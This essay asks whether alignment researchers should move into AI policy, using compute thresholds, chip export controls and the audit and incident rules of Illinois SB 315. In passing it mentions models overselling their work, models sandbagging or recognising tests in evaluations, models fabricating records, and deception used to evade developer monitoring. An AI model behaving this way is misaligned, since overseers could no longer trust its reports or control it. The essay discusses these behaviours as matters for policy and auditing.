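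The user also has to notice when the assistant is wrong. The social scientists who gave everyone similar marks would have had the same trouble judging an assistant's answers. Greenblatt's 2026 examples of Claude overselling its work suggest this is a practical problem, but they don't show how well officials judge technical questions with a model's help. Researchers could test this directly by giving evaluation reports with known flaws to three groups, officials with an assistant, officials without one, and experienced evaluators, and counting the flaws each group found.

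An assistant is probably already good enough for the aide's questions about compute thresholds, because the aide can check its answers against published sources. It can also give a generalist a sensible list of questions about an evaluation and help them learn the subject faster. But the generalist would still need an evaluator to say which questions matter most, and the developer to supply any unpublished information.

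### When an alignment researcher has an edge

Where a job needs only interactional expertise, an alignment researcher starts ahead, but a capable generalist can catch up. The head start matters most if the important decisions about AI come within the next year or two, before a newcomer has time to learn. It matters much less if the ministry already employs a generalist who has spent a year or two talking to evaluators.

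Alignment researchers have a lasting edge less often, and only in jobs that need contributory expertise in ML or alignment, or current inside knowledge of how developers build their models. An employer can usually tell whether a job is one of these by asking whether the person hired will have to design or run experiments, or know things about frontier models that developers have not made public.

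## The argument that AI policy is short of technical people

Career advisers make a broader case for moving than the one from contributory expertise. They tell almost anyone with a technical background to think about AI policy, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. Good AI policy depends on technical detail.
2. The bodies that make AI policy have too few people who understand that detail.
3. Technical people can learn the policy side of the work.
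4. Technical people should therefore consider moving into policy.

The main statements of this argument are *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, a March 2024 newsletter post by 80,000 Hours, and *Technical governance*, the charity's longer 2026 career review. The charity wrote the 2024 post for readers who assumed that safety research was the main path for anyone with technical ability. The post says little about what someone who has already spent five years on alignment would give up by moving into policy.

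### Policy depends on technical detail

80,000 Hours gives the example of a rule on chip exports. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of AI chips above a set level of performance. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed to fall just under the limit. Such controls have plenty of political support. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a different loophole, which let companies use restricted chips remotely through the cloud.

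Watermarking is another case, according to Bucknall's *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (2025). A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated text or images that lets software identify them later, and policymakers promoted watermarking while its effectiveness was still uncertain. In *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues also found significant gaps between what policy documents from the EU, the US and China called for and what existing tools could do.

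The first premise is therefore sound, but it doesn't establish which technical details matter. The export rule needed a hardware engineer more than an alignment researcher. Technical detail is also only part of policy work, and interface's *Open problems in technical AI governance* warns that a purely "techno-solutionist" approach to AI policy is unlikely to succeed.

### How good is the evidence of a shortage?

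There is much less evidence for the second premise. 80,000 Hours relied in 2024 on conversations with unnamed experts in Washington, and referred readers to a blog post by Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, for more detail. In the 2026 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that there are "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them", but gave no count of vacancies or applicants. Heim also commented on drafts of that review and of *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, which made the same case earlier, so these sources are less independent of one another than they look.

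80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that pays for work on AI risk. It also lists Coefficient Giving among the top organisations in technical governance. It runs a job board and an advising service, so it has some stake in people changing jobs. The claim could still be true, because an organisation that talks to employers may well hear of a shortage before anyone measures it, but an outsider has no way to check.

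The supply has also grown since 2024. Heim (2025), in *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, said that technical AI governance had grown from a niche into a field with hundreds of practitioners. His examples of their work included estimating AI's demand for computing power and energy, comparing American and Chinese chip production, and finding ways to verify that countries and companies keep their commitments. Energy analysts, hardware engineers and cryptographers could do much of this work.

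One small survey, from about 2023, gives more detail about what employers want. Its author interviewed "a small number" of people who were hiring in AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI developers, and talked to two more people about technical work. The author spent about five hours talking to employers, by their own estimate. All the employers wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals, which requires judging whether a policy would do good overall and working out what a particular official or company would have to do to carry it out. The author thought few people could do both. Research posts did not require a scientific background, though comfort with numbers helped.

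Later work has not improved the evidence much. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an analyst gathered every post and document on hiring in the field that they could find in late April, and judged that the only available sources were often outdated or unreliable.

### Can technical people learn policy?

The advisers disagree about how much technical people need to learn to work in policy. According to *Techies Wanted*, another article encouraging them to move into the field, most of the roles require neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills. 80,000 Hours says in its 2026 review that political and bureaucratic skills are just as important in policy work, though they may matter less in a team of technical colleagues.

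Part of the disagreement comes from treating different jobs as one. *Techies Wanted* covers model evaluation, computer security and forecasting as well as policymaking. Someone who finds meetings difficult can still be a good evaluator, but a policy adviser who can't get on with the lawyers they work with is unlikely to last, however well they understand reinforcement learning.

Nobody in this debate has measured how well technical people do once they have the job. The advisers report what employers say they want, and the most concrete figures describe where people end up working. The founder of ML4Good, a series of AI safety training camps, says that about 150 of its roughly 400 former participants now work in the field, some of them at the EU AI Office and AISI. This shows that employers will hire technical people, but someone would have to compare them with generalists in similar posts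 to show that they do the work better.

### Does the argument apply to alignment researchers?

Both 80,000 Hours' 2024 post and its later review say that employers in Washington often value fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in ML. This weakens the case for moving alignment researchers into policy. If a bachelor's degree is enough for a job, a great many graduates could take it, and they would give up much less valuable work to do so.

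The same review is more encouraging for alignment researchers where it describes research jobs. 80,000 Hours says that technical governance research requires many of the same skills as safety research, and it lists among the employers METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. An alignment researcher would fit in well at either. But a researcher who moves to Apollo from another group that tests models for deception has hardly changed fields, and the move would not help a ministry that has nobody who can understand the results.

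The 2023 survey contains the best evidence in favour of researchers. It reports a particular shortage of technical people who can answer questions that nobody has yet made precise, such as how good decentralised training (training one model on computers in many different places) will get. A think tank can pay a contractor to answer a precise question, but it can't easily do so when working out what to ask is half the job. Researchers get far more practice at that than people who have only taken courses.

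This finding favours researchers over graduates, but it came from the part of the survey that was based on two people. The example is also about distributed computing, where an engineer who has trained large models would probably know more than someone who studies deception. It would be stronger evidence for alignment researchers if the vague question had been whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use.

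### Are generalists scarcer?

Two analyses from the spring of 2026 identify a serious shortage of generalists in AI safety, and the first calls it the tightest constraint. The analyses were done separately, but both relied partly on conversations with leaders of organisations in the same small field. The generalists they had in mind were mostly programme managers, operations staff and people who start or run organisations, and less so policy advisers or lawyers.

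The first comes from two organisations that support people entering the field, and draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000–2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for everyone else, with about 300 places. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract zero to five. They announced a training programme for generalists in the same article.

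The second analysis draws on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from organisations that work on governance or on recruiting people to the field. Its results were more mixed. The leader of a small research organisation said hiring generalists was no longer among its main problems, because it had recently filled a post through a personal contact. Several others said they had enough keen beginners but lacked senior people with long experience outside AI safety.

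Employers probably create part of this shortage. The vacancies that attract no more than five qualified candidates often receive hundreds of applications, but applicants count as qualified only if they know the field and share its aims. Several people in the second analysis thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. A commenter who had run an AI safety group doubted this, and suspected that people who say so have low standards. If weeks are enough, employers could fill many of these posts by hiring from outside the field. Either way, a safety non-profit's trouble finding a programme manager is weak evidence about what a government department lacks.

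The first analysis also suggests which alignment researchers should move. According to the analysis, some people who would make good organisers become researchers because the fellowships lead there. They would give up little by leaving research, and they already know the field, which employers complain that outsiders don't. But the reason to hire them is their skill at organising. Their ML training is useful mainly because it gave them a few years among the people they would now manage.

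### Are advocates scarcer?

The case for advocates rests largely on one 2025 count by the director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington. He sorted people working on US AI governance by job title, using websites and LinkedIn profiles, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

He compares the researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor who makes a thousand builders slightly more productive is worth employing, but if only two people are on the site, both should be building. He thinks research on AI governance changes what developers do only if someone persuades a legislator to act on it. He would therefore move as many academic researchers as possible into advocacy, even if they needed months to learn the job.

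The count is rough. It leaves out government employees, most professors and the ten staff of his own group, and he has not published the list of names. He still gets a ratio of nearly three to one after allowing for the time researchers spend talking to officials. He also had a stake in the answer, since most big AI safety funders had turned his group down.

A ratio alone cannot show that advocates are scarce. Three researchers for each advocate might be reasonable if AI rules usually failed because they were badly drafted, but far too many if nobody in Congress had heard of the problem. He believes even a rough policy would be much better than none, and that news coverage and lobbying affect what passes more than a policy's quality does. The chip rule is a difficult case for this view, because it took effect but a manufacturer got round it within months.

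His experiences in Congress are better evidence about who should move. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025 he met a member of the House who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works, and in April a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. These stories support the advisers' second premise better than anything the advisers cite, but a generalist who had read about AI for a few weeks could have answered every one of these people. He adds that the best advocates tend to be extroverts who like meeting strangers, and that few researchers are.

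### Is political will scarcer?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that AI policy is short of politicians who want to act. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. As a result, known safety measures go unused. For example, governments have still not required companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, although experts have recommended this for years. On this view, a better-designed rule would achieve little because hardly anyone in power wants it yet.

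Some of the evidence is good. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission staff held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Other figures are less reliable. CeSIA's head reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A commenter used an AI model to read all the submissions and found that 108 of them (7%) raised loss of control or something like it. CeSIA's head replied that fewer than 1% wrote openly about extinction or the disempowerment of humanity.

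The author also says that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. If a handful means five, the number has actually doubled about every 14 months. That is slow enough to support the diagnosis. However, the essay's ratio of researchers to advocates comes from the 2025 count, so the ratio isn't independent evidence.

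CeSIA's head declares an interest, since the think tank does the kind of work the essay recommends. The essay also cites research by Broockman and Kalla that weakens its case. Ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective forms of persuasion tested, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people, but one could also conclude that persuasion is a poor use of scarce researchers' time.

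The essay's author says that people with technical backgrounds often do very well in advocacy groups, especially alongside colleagues who know how institutions work. This is plausible, though no figures support it. The essay also suggests that alignment researchers can help policy through their research. Its author now uses a paper on agentic misalignment in every presentation to policymakers, because it is the best demonstration that a leading model could be dangerous. Those experiments may have done more to build political will than the researchers would have done by attending the meetings themselves.

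*Building technology to drive AI governance* disputes both the political diagnosis and the advisers' conclusion. Its author works at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI agents, and argues that for technical people, "wading into politics means giving up your main comparative advantage". In the author's view, voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI, but regulators lack ways to measure what they want to regulate. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models with standardised, up-to-date methods, but without shared, repeatable tests, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. Good tests also take a lot of work, and one set often takes METR several months of staff time.

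The author supports this with historical examples. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fuel. But the author chose cases in which measurement worked. Another of the examples, the Keeling curve, has recorded rising carbon dioxide since 1958, yet emissions kept growing for decades. Transluce also promotes itself with this diagnosis, as CeSIA does with its own. The diagnosis is still the most encouraging one for alignment researchers, because building evaluations is close to what many of them do, and they would have to change projects more than careers.

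AI policy is probably short of technical knowledge on some issues and political will on others. Congress largely agrees about restricting chips, so whether the rule works depends on its wording, and a hardware engineer could be more useful there than another advocate. Far fewer politicians have thought about losing control of advanced AI, and even a perfectly drafted bill on that subject might not get a sponsor.

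### A writer who changed sides

One writer originally urged people early in their careers to try technical safety research for a few months before settling on anything else. The writer estimated that only 100–200 people were doing this research full-time, and argued that other work on AI would achieve its purpose only if researchers eventually solved the technical problems. In May 2023 the writer withdrew this conclusion and said that most people early in their careers should go into governance, whether through research, policy work or advocacy, because governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so.

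Garriga-Alonso left for nearly the opposite reason, that alignment was turning out to be easy. Either belief lowers the value of further alignment research, but laws that slow down or stop dangerous projects become more important only if alignment is too hard. If default training is enough, those laws lose much of their purpose. Someone who expects it to be enough therefore can't simply reuse the writer's argument, and has to base the case for policy on other dangers, such as misuse of AI or extreme concentration of power.

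The writer had already softened the original advice on one point, after a commenter objected that technical study takes time away from learning about policy. The writer accepted that a computer science degree might help someone who wants to work in government, but that a few months of teaching oneself ML could do more harm than good. This point concerns beginners, who have not yet spent that time on technical training. The May 2023 advice was also for beginners, and it made an exception for people with outstanding talent for alignment research. Someone already working as an alignment researcher is much more likely than a beginner to qualify for that exception.

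## Governance problems where machine-learning knowledge decides the outcome, and where it does not

A fairly good test of whether an ML researcher would help to solve a policy problem is to imagine a competent generalist writing the policy after a few hours of advice from an expert, and ask whether it would fail in a way that an ML researcher would have foreseen. A general shortage of technical people in AI policy doesn't show which problems meet this test.

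The test allows for a few hours of advice because almost any ministry can arrange that much. *Techies Wanted* describes an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) takes only a small fraction of the computation used to train the original model. Learning this apparently persuaded the policymaker to support restrictions on the open release of some models. The fact mattered, but anyone who works with AI could have explained it in a minute. Policymakers can get facts like this by phoning an expert, so their need for them is a weak reason for the expert to change careers.

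Failures that only a hardware engineer or a lawyer would have foreseen don't count either. Almost any failure looks predictable afterwards, so the best evidence is a warning or remedy that someone offered beforehand.

### A compute threshold in numbers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26.

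A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations. That is 10% below the EU's threshold, and training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model over it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the convenience of combining model size and amount of data in a single number as a main reason for using compute.

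A generalist can do this calculation, but deciding what to include is harder, and so is judging whether a regulator can still learn much from the total about what the model can do.

Developers now follow the first training run with reinforcement learning (RL). If a rule counts only the first run, the developer in the example can add as much RL as it likes and stay below the threshold, but if the rule counts both, RL that uses just over a ninth of the original compute would cross it. The simple formula also misses much of the compute in RL, which is used to generate attempts for the grader to score. Regulators have mostly dealt with this. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and Illinois's definition mentions reinforcement learning.

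The European Commission has been more lenient with companies that modify someone else's model. Its *General FAQ* says such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which in the example would be 3 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. An ML researcher would notice this gap at once, but the Commission set the threshold high to spare small firms. Knowing about fine-tuning isn't enough to judge whether that was a good trade-off.

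Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability while its own training stays well below the compute threshold. New York's legislators foresaw this, and their original RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). They then aligned the act with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives only 10^26 operations as the amended definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists two remaining differences in scope from California's law, neither of them about distillation. So the distillation clause was dropped even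 though New York had the technical knowledge. In the EU, a smaller version of a large model remains under the rules for general-purpose models if the large one met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The most serious difficulty is the compute that a model uses at run time, after training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that uses more run-time compute. The figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a model trained with a tenth of the EU's limit could match one trained with ten times the limit. Ansari also compared the EU's act, a US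 executive order that is no longer in force and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them contains an obligation that depends on run-time compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that adding run-time compute to the total would not fix this, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. He suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models that developers have trained further to benefit from long reasoning. He also thinks the loophole has limits, because someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual run-time compute might need a good deal of research to use most of it well.

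Pistillo and Villalobos had made a similar proposal a month earlier, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). It concerns model expansion, in which a developer builds a larger model from a smaller one it has already trained. They assume that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, and they propose halving the threshold for such models, to 5 × 10^24 in the EU. The model in the example would exceed that threshold if its developer had built it this way.

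The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". It can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses such risk. The Commission also consulted a standing pool of experts on how to classify models, so it got much of the ML knowledge it needed as advice.

Compute thresholds therefore only partly pass the foresight test. A few hours of advice would have been enough to include RL in the compute count and draft a clause on distillation. Run-time compute was harder to foresee. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, weeks before OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. A generalist who asked an expert about loopholes that summer might not have heard about this one. An ML researcher who followed training research closely would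 have had a better chance of spotting it, even without having worked on alignment.

### Chip export controls

The US restrictions on selling AI chips to China failed for lack of a different kind of expert. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded a limit on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The altered version for Chinese customers, the A800, calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so the rule did not cover it.

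The slower links made little difference to customers. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links waste some time, but engineers can divide up the work so that the chips communicate less. The A800 could still do complex AI work and was a top seller in China until the US revised the rule in October 2023, according to an analysis by Reinsch and colleagues quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues). The revision dropped the condition on data exchange, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the rule by slowing the links. It also limited processing power relative to a chip's area, which made it harder to get round the rule with many small chips.

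A chip designer would have foreseen the A800, and an engineer who trains models across thousands of chips probably would have too, because both would have known that a manufacturer can lower one specification without designing a new chip. Someone who studies deception in language models has no particular reason to know this.

The controls also had a legal gap, because a Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in a data centre abroad without taking delivery of any. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the bureau regulate and license remote access and penalise violations. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the bureau has spent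 about 15 years trying to clarify how export controls apply to the cloud.

People had therefore seen the problem long before. An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 and died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). More technical advice would hardly have saved it, because it lacked a place on the Senate's agenda. Engineers would have more to do if the bill became law, because cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. The industry already expects higher costs and complaints about privacy.

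### Which backgrounds the technical work needs

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues arrange the technical tasks of AI governance in a grid covering four areas: data, compute, models and the use of models. In each area, a regulator may need to assess something, get access to it, verify claims about it or keep it secure. Two further tasks, turning goals into technical requirements and monitoring the industry, apply to all four areas. The grid contains 38 problem areas, with a guide to which ones may suit readers of different backgrounds.

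The relevant expertise in that guide depends heavily on the subject. By a count of its entries, people with a background in ML theory or applied ML match 29 of the 38 areas, cryptographers 17 and hardware engineers 11. But in the eight areas that concern compute, hardware engineers match all eight, cryptographers six and ML people four, so the A800 was not an isolated case.

The guide has no entry for alignment, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues leave out work that directly makes models safer. An alignment researcher counts here only as someone who knows ML. A few of the listed questions are still close to alignment research, such as how to find what an evaluation misses and how to learn about a model's limits from its internals.

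*Techies Wanted* divides the work in much the same way. It recommends compute governance particularly to hardware engineers, and security to people with a habit of looking for weaknesses. Security jobs such as vetting staff or guarding buildings may not require writing software. It also includes technical work that reduces the drawbacks of regulation. If a government restricted the release of model weights, outside researchers would lose the chance to study them, but a software platform could restore some of that access under controlled conditions. The paper also concedes that much alignment research could count as governance work, because a government might one day require developers to use a technique that alignment researchers had perfected, in which case those researchers would help most by continuing their alignment work.

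### Revenue, audits and incidents in Illinois

A single statute can contain some rules that need ML knowledge and others that don't. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue, including affiliates, of more than $500 million.

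Setting the revenue threshold took no knowledge of ML. California already used the same figure, and an accountant can check it. The threshold could still miss a new company that raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model before it had many customers, but a venture capitalist would think of that at least as soon as an ML researcher would.

From 2028 each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and, as the act requires, with its own safety framework. An ordinary auditing firm could confirm that the framework exists, that the company has reviewed it within the year and that a senior person is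 in charge of it.

Suppose, though, that a company commits in its framework to testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and reports that the model failed the tasks. The model may have failed because it refused to try or recognised the test. The company would then have completed every step and learned very little. A generalist could learn about this danger in an afternoon, but it takes someone who has run such tests to tell whether it has affected a particular set of results. This is the clearest case so far of a problem that passes the foresight test, and alignment researchers' experience is relevant to it as well as their degrees.

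An evaluator might have added to the act's provisions on audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the act as requiring auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The act itself requires only that they have experience of employing or contracting with people who have that expertise. Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, though the company can stop them taking notes or copies. The section on audits doesn't expressly entitle them to run their own tests, a right that an evaluator would probably have asked for first.

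Audits will probably employ few specialists, perhaps a few dozen, mostly at private firms. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even fewer companies meet the revenue threshold.

SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as New York does, while California allows 15 days. Choosing a deadline is ordinary regulatory work, but defining an incident is harder. Three of the act's four kinds of incident require actual harm. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, for example, only if the theft results in death or injury. A security engineer would object that a thief may not use the weights for months, and a report made that late is of little use.

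The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model fabricated records in ordinary use, as some have in OpenAI's tests, somebody would have to decide whether it had deceived the developer or only the user, whether it had done so intentionally or by mistake, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they might never start at a company where nobody can make these judgements. Alignment researchers are among the few people who study these distinctions professionally.

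### Liability and international agreements

Liability rules decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. California's SB 1047, which never became law, would have made developers liable and let them choose their own safety measures, according to *Techies Wanted*. Victims can't sue under Illinois's frontier AI act, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, while the EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An economist could predict whether the Illinois penalties are too small to change what companies do. A court may well need an ML expert to explain whether a model contributed to some harm, but courts hire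 experts one case at a time.

International agreements need much more technical work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit training compute. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and the loosest above 10^27, a thousandfold difference. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would be illegal under the strictest limit and permitted under the other three. ML researchers could help to narrow the part of that gap that comes from disagreement about how dangerous such a model is, but not the part that comes from disagreement about how much risk to accept.

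Each country would want to know that the others were keeping to the limit, whatever it was. Ansari's earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm the training compute a developer reports. In the later paper, Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models at run time. Fifteen use technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a technically capable state running its own models, which is the kind of opponent a treaty has to guard against.

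Most of the unsolved problems here are about proving where a chip is, making hardware that nobody can tamper with unnoticed, and checking what a data centre has been computing without seeing its secrets. Hardware engineers and cryptographers are best suited to these problems, much as seismologists were to verifying bans on nuclear tests. ML researchers matter for one part of the problem, telling training from ordinary use. An inspector may try to do this from the pattern of activity on the chips, but a cheat can add noise or split the work between data centres. RL training is easier to disguise, because a model generating attempts for a grader looks a lot like a model answering customers. Somebody who runs RL for a living would see straight away that a treaty limiting training but not ordinary use could fail for this reason.

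### Agencies and coalitions

The design of an agency depends mainly on law. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license independent organisations to check developers' work. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, this official could also raise the compute and revenue thresholds without a new law, which is a sensible way to handle the growing number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

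The bill would also override the parts of state laws that deal with transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 315. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill does not make this override depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could remain in force, and neither the states nor the federal government would regulate these matters. Adding one sentence to the bill would prevent this. It is the worst flaw in any of the bills discussed here, and an ML researcher would almost certainly have missed it.

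Once the agency existed, it would need ML staff fairly soon, because within 180 days the under secretary would have to issue criteria for when a developer has changed a model enough for it to count as a new one. A generalist might well base these criteria on the amount of additional compute, and so miss a short fine-tuning run that removes a model's safeguards.

Winning votes doesn't require ML knowledge. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and it became law although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. It presumably helped that most of the duties matched laws the companies already faced in California and New York. Legislators and lobbyists have the skill to judge which concessions would win the support of companies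 and both parties.

Of the problems below, two depend chiefly on what alignment researchers know: auditing safety claims and recognising deception.

| Problem | Decisive expertise | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| What a training-compute threshold should count | How developers train and distil models | ML researchers or engineers, as occasional advisers |
| Run-time compute | Current research on training and reasoning | ML researchers |
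| Performance limits for exported chips | Chip design and links between chips | Hardware engineers |
| Remote access to chips | Export law and getting a bill through the Senate | Lawyers and legislators |
| Revenue thresholds | Company finance | Generalists |
| Audits of safety claims | How tests of models mislead | Alignment researchers and evaluators, alongside ordinary auditors |
| Reports of stolen weights | How attackers use what they steal | Security engineers |
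| Reports of deceptive models | Telling deception from error | Alignment researchers |
| Liability | Law and economic incentives | Lawyers and economists |
| Verifying international agreements | Secure hardware and cryptography, with ML to spot disguised training | Hardware engineers and cryptographers, with some ML researchers |
| Agency design | Administrative and constitutional law | Lawyers, with ML staff to write the technical rules |
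| Coalition-building | Negotiation and knowledge of the legislature | Generalists |

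## The roles scientists take when they advise on policy

An alignment researcher who moves into policy could offer a minister a published finding, an answer to a question, a recommendation or a list of options. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke assigns each of these to a separate role. ML knowledge matters far more in some of these roles than in others.

### Pielke's four roles

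Pielke explains the roles by imagining a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A pure scientist gives the visitor some facts about a healthy diet and takes no further interest. A science arbiter acts like a hotel concierge and answers whatever the visitor asks. An issue advocate steers the visitor towards one favourite restaurant. An honest broker of policy alternatives describes all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose.

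An arbiter answers the factual questions a decision-maker considers relevant without saying what to prefer, according to the Swiss science website naturalsciences.ch. In government, the arbiter is often an expert committee, and the website gives Switzerland's Covid-19 taskforce as an example. An honest broker can also raise options the decision-maker hadn't thought of. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Pielke's definition of this role as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", so that decision-makers can narrow it according to their own values.

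The role a scientist should take depends on how far people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. In Pielke's thought experiment, people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is approaching. They all want to survive, so once they know where it is heading, they will know whether to go down to the basement. In cases like this, Pielke recommends the pure scientist, or the arbiter if decision-makers have questions to ask. The same people then have to decide whether to allow abortion in their community, and more research won't make them agree. When values conflict like this, or the facts remain very uncertain, a scientist who takes part has to be an advocate or an honest broker, depending on whether they want to narrow the options or widen them.

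Pielke thinks a democracy needs all four roles. He objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist promotes a favoured policy while claiming only to report the science. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he warns that people who call themselves science communicators without thinking about their role easily slip into stealth advocacy.

The question of how fast AI should develop is much more like the abortion question than the tornado question. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both warned of AI's dangers at the same Washington conference. According to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*, Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI, and Trump called such warnings a "hoax". Whether a model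 recognised a particular test is more like the tornado question, because everyone can use the right answer and an experiment might provide it. Much of the work of auditing safety claims involves answering questions like that.

### Jasanoff's objection

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of question so cleanly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators, she argued that advisers and officials negotiate the line between science and policy as they go along. For instance, whether a chemical causes tumours in rats is a scientific question, but how many tumours are enough to treat it as a danger to people depends partly on how cautious to be. Whoever gets to classify that second question as scientific gains some control over the answer.

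AI evaluators face the same difficulty. An evaluator who reports that a model gives no serious help with making a weapon has already decided how much help is serious, and a minister might have set a different threshold.

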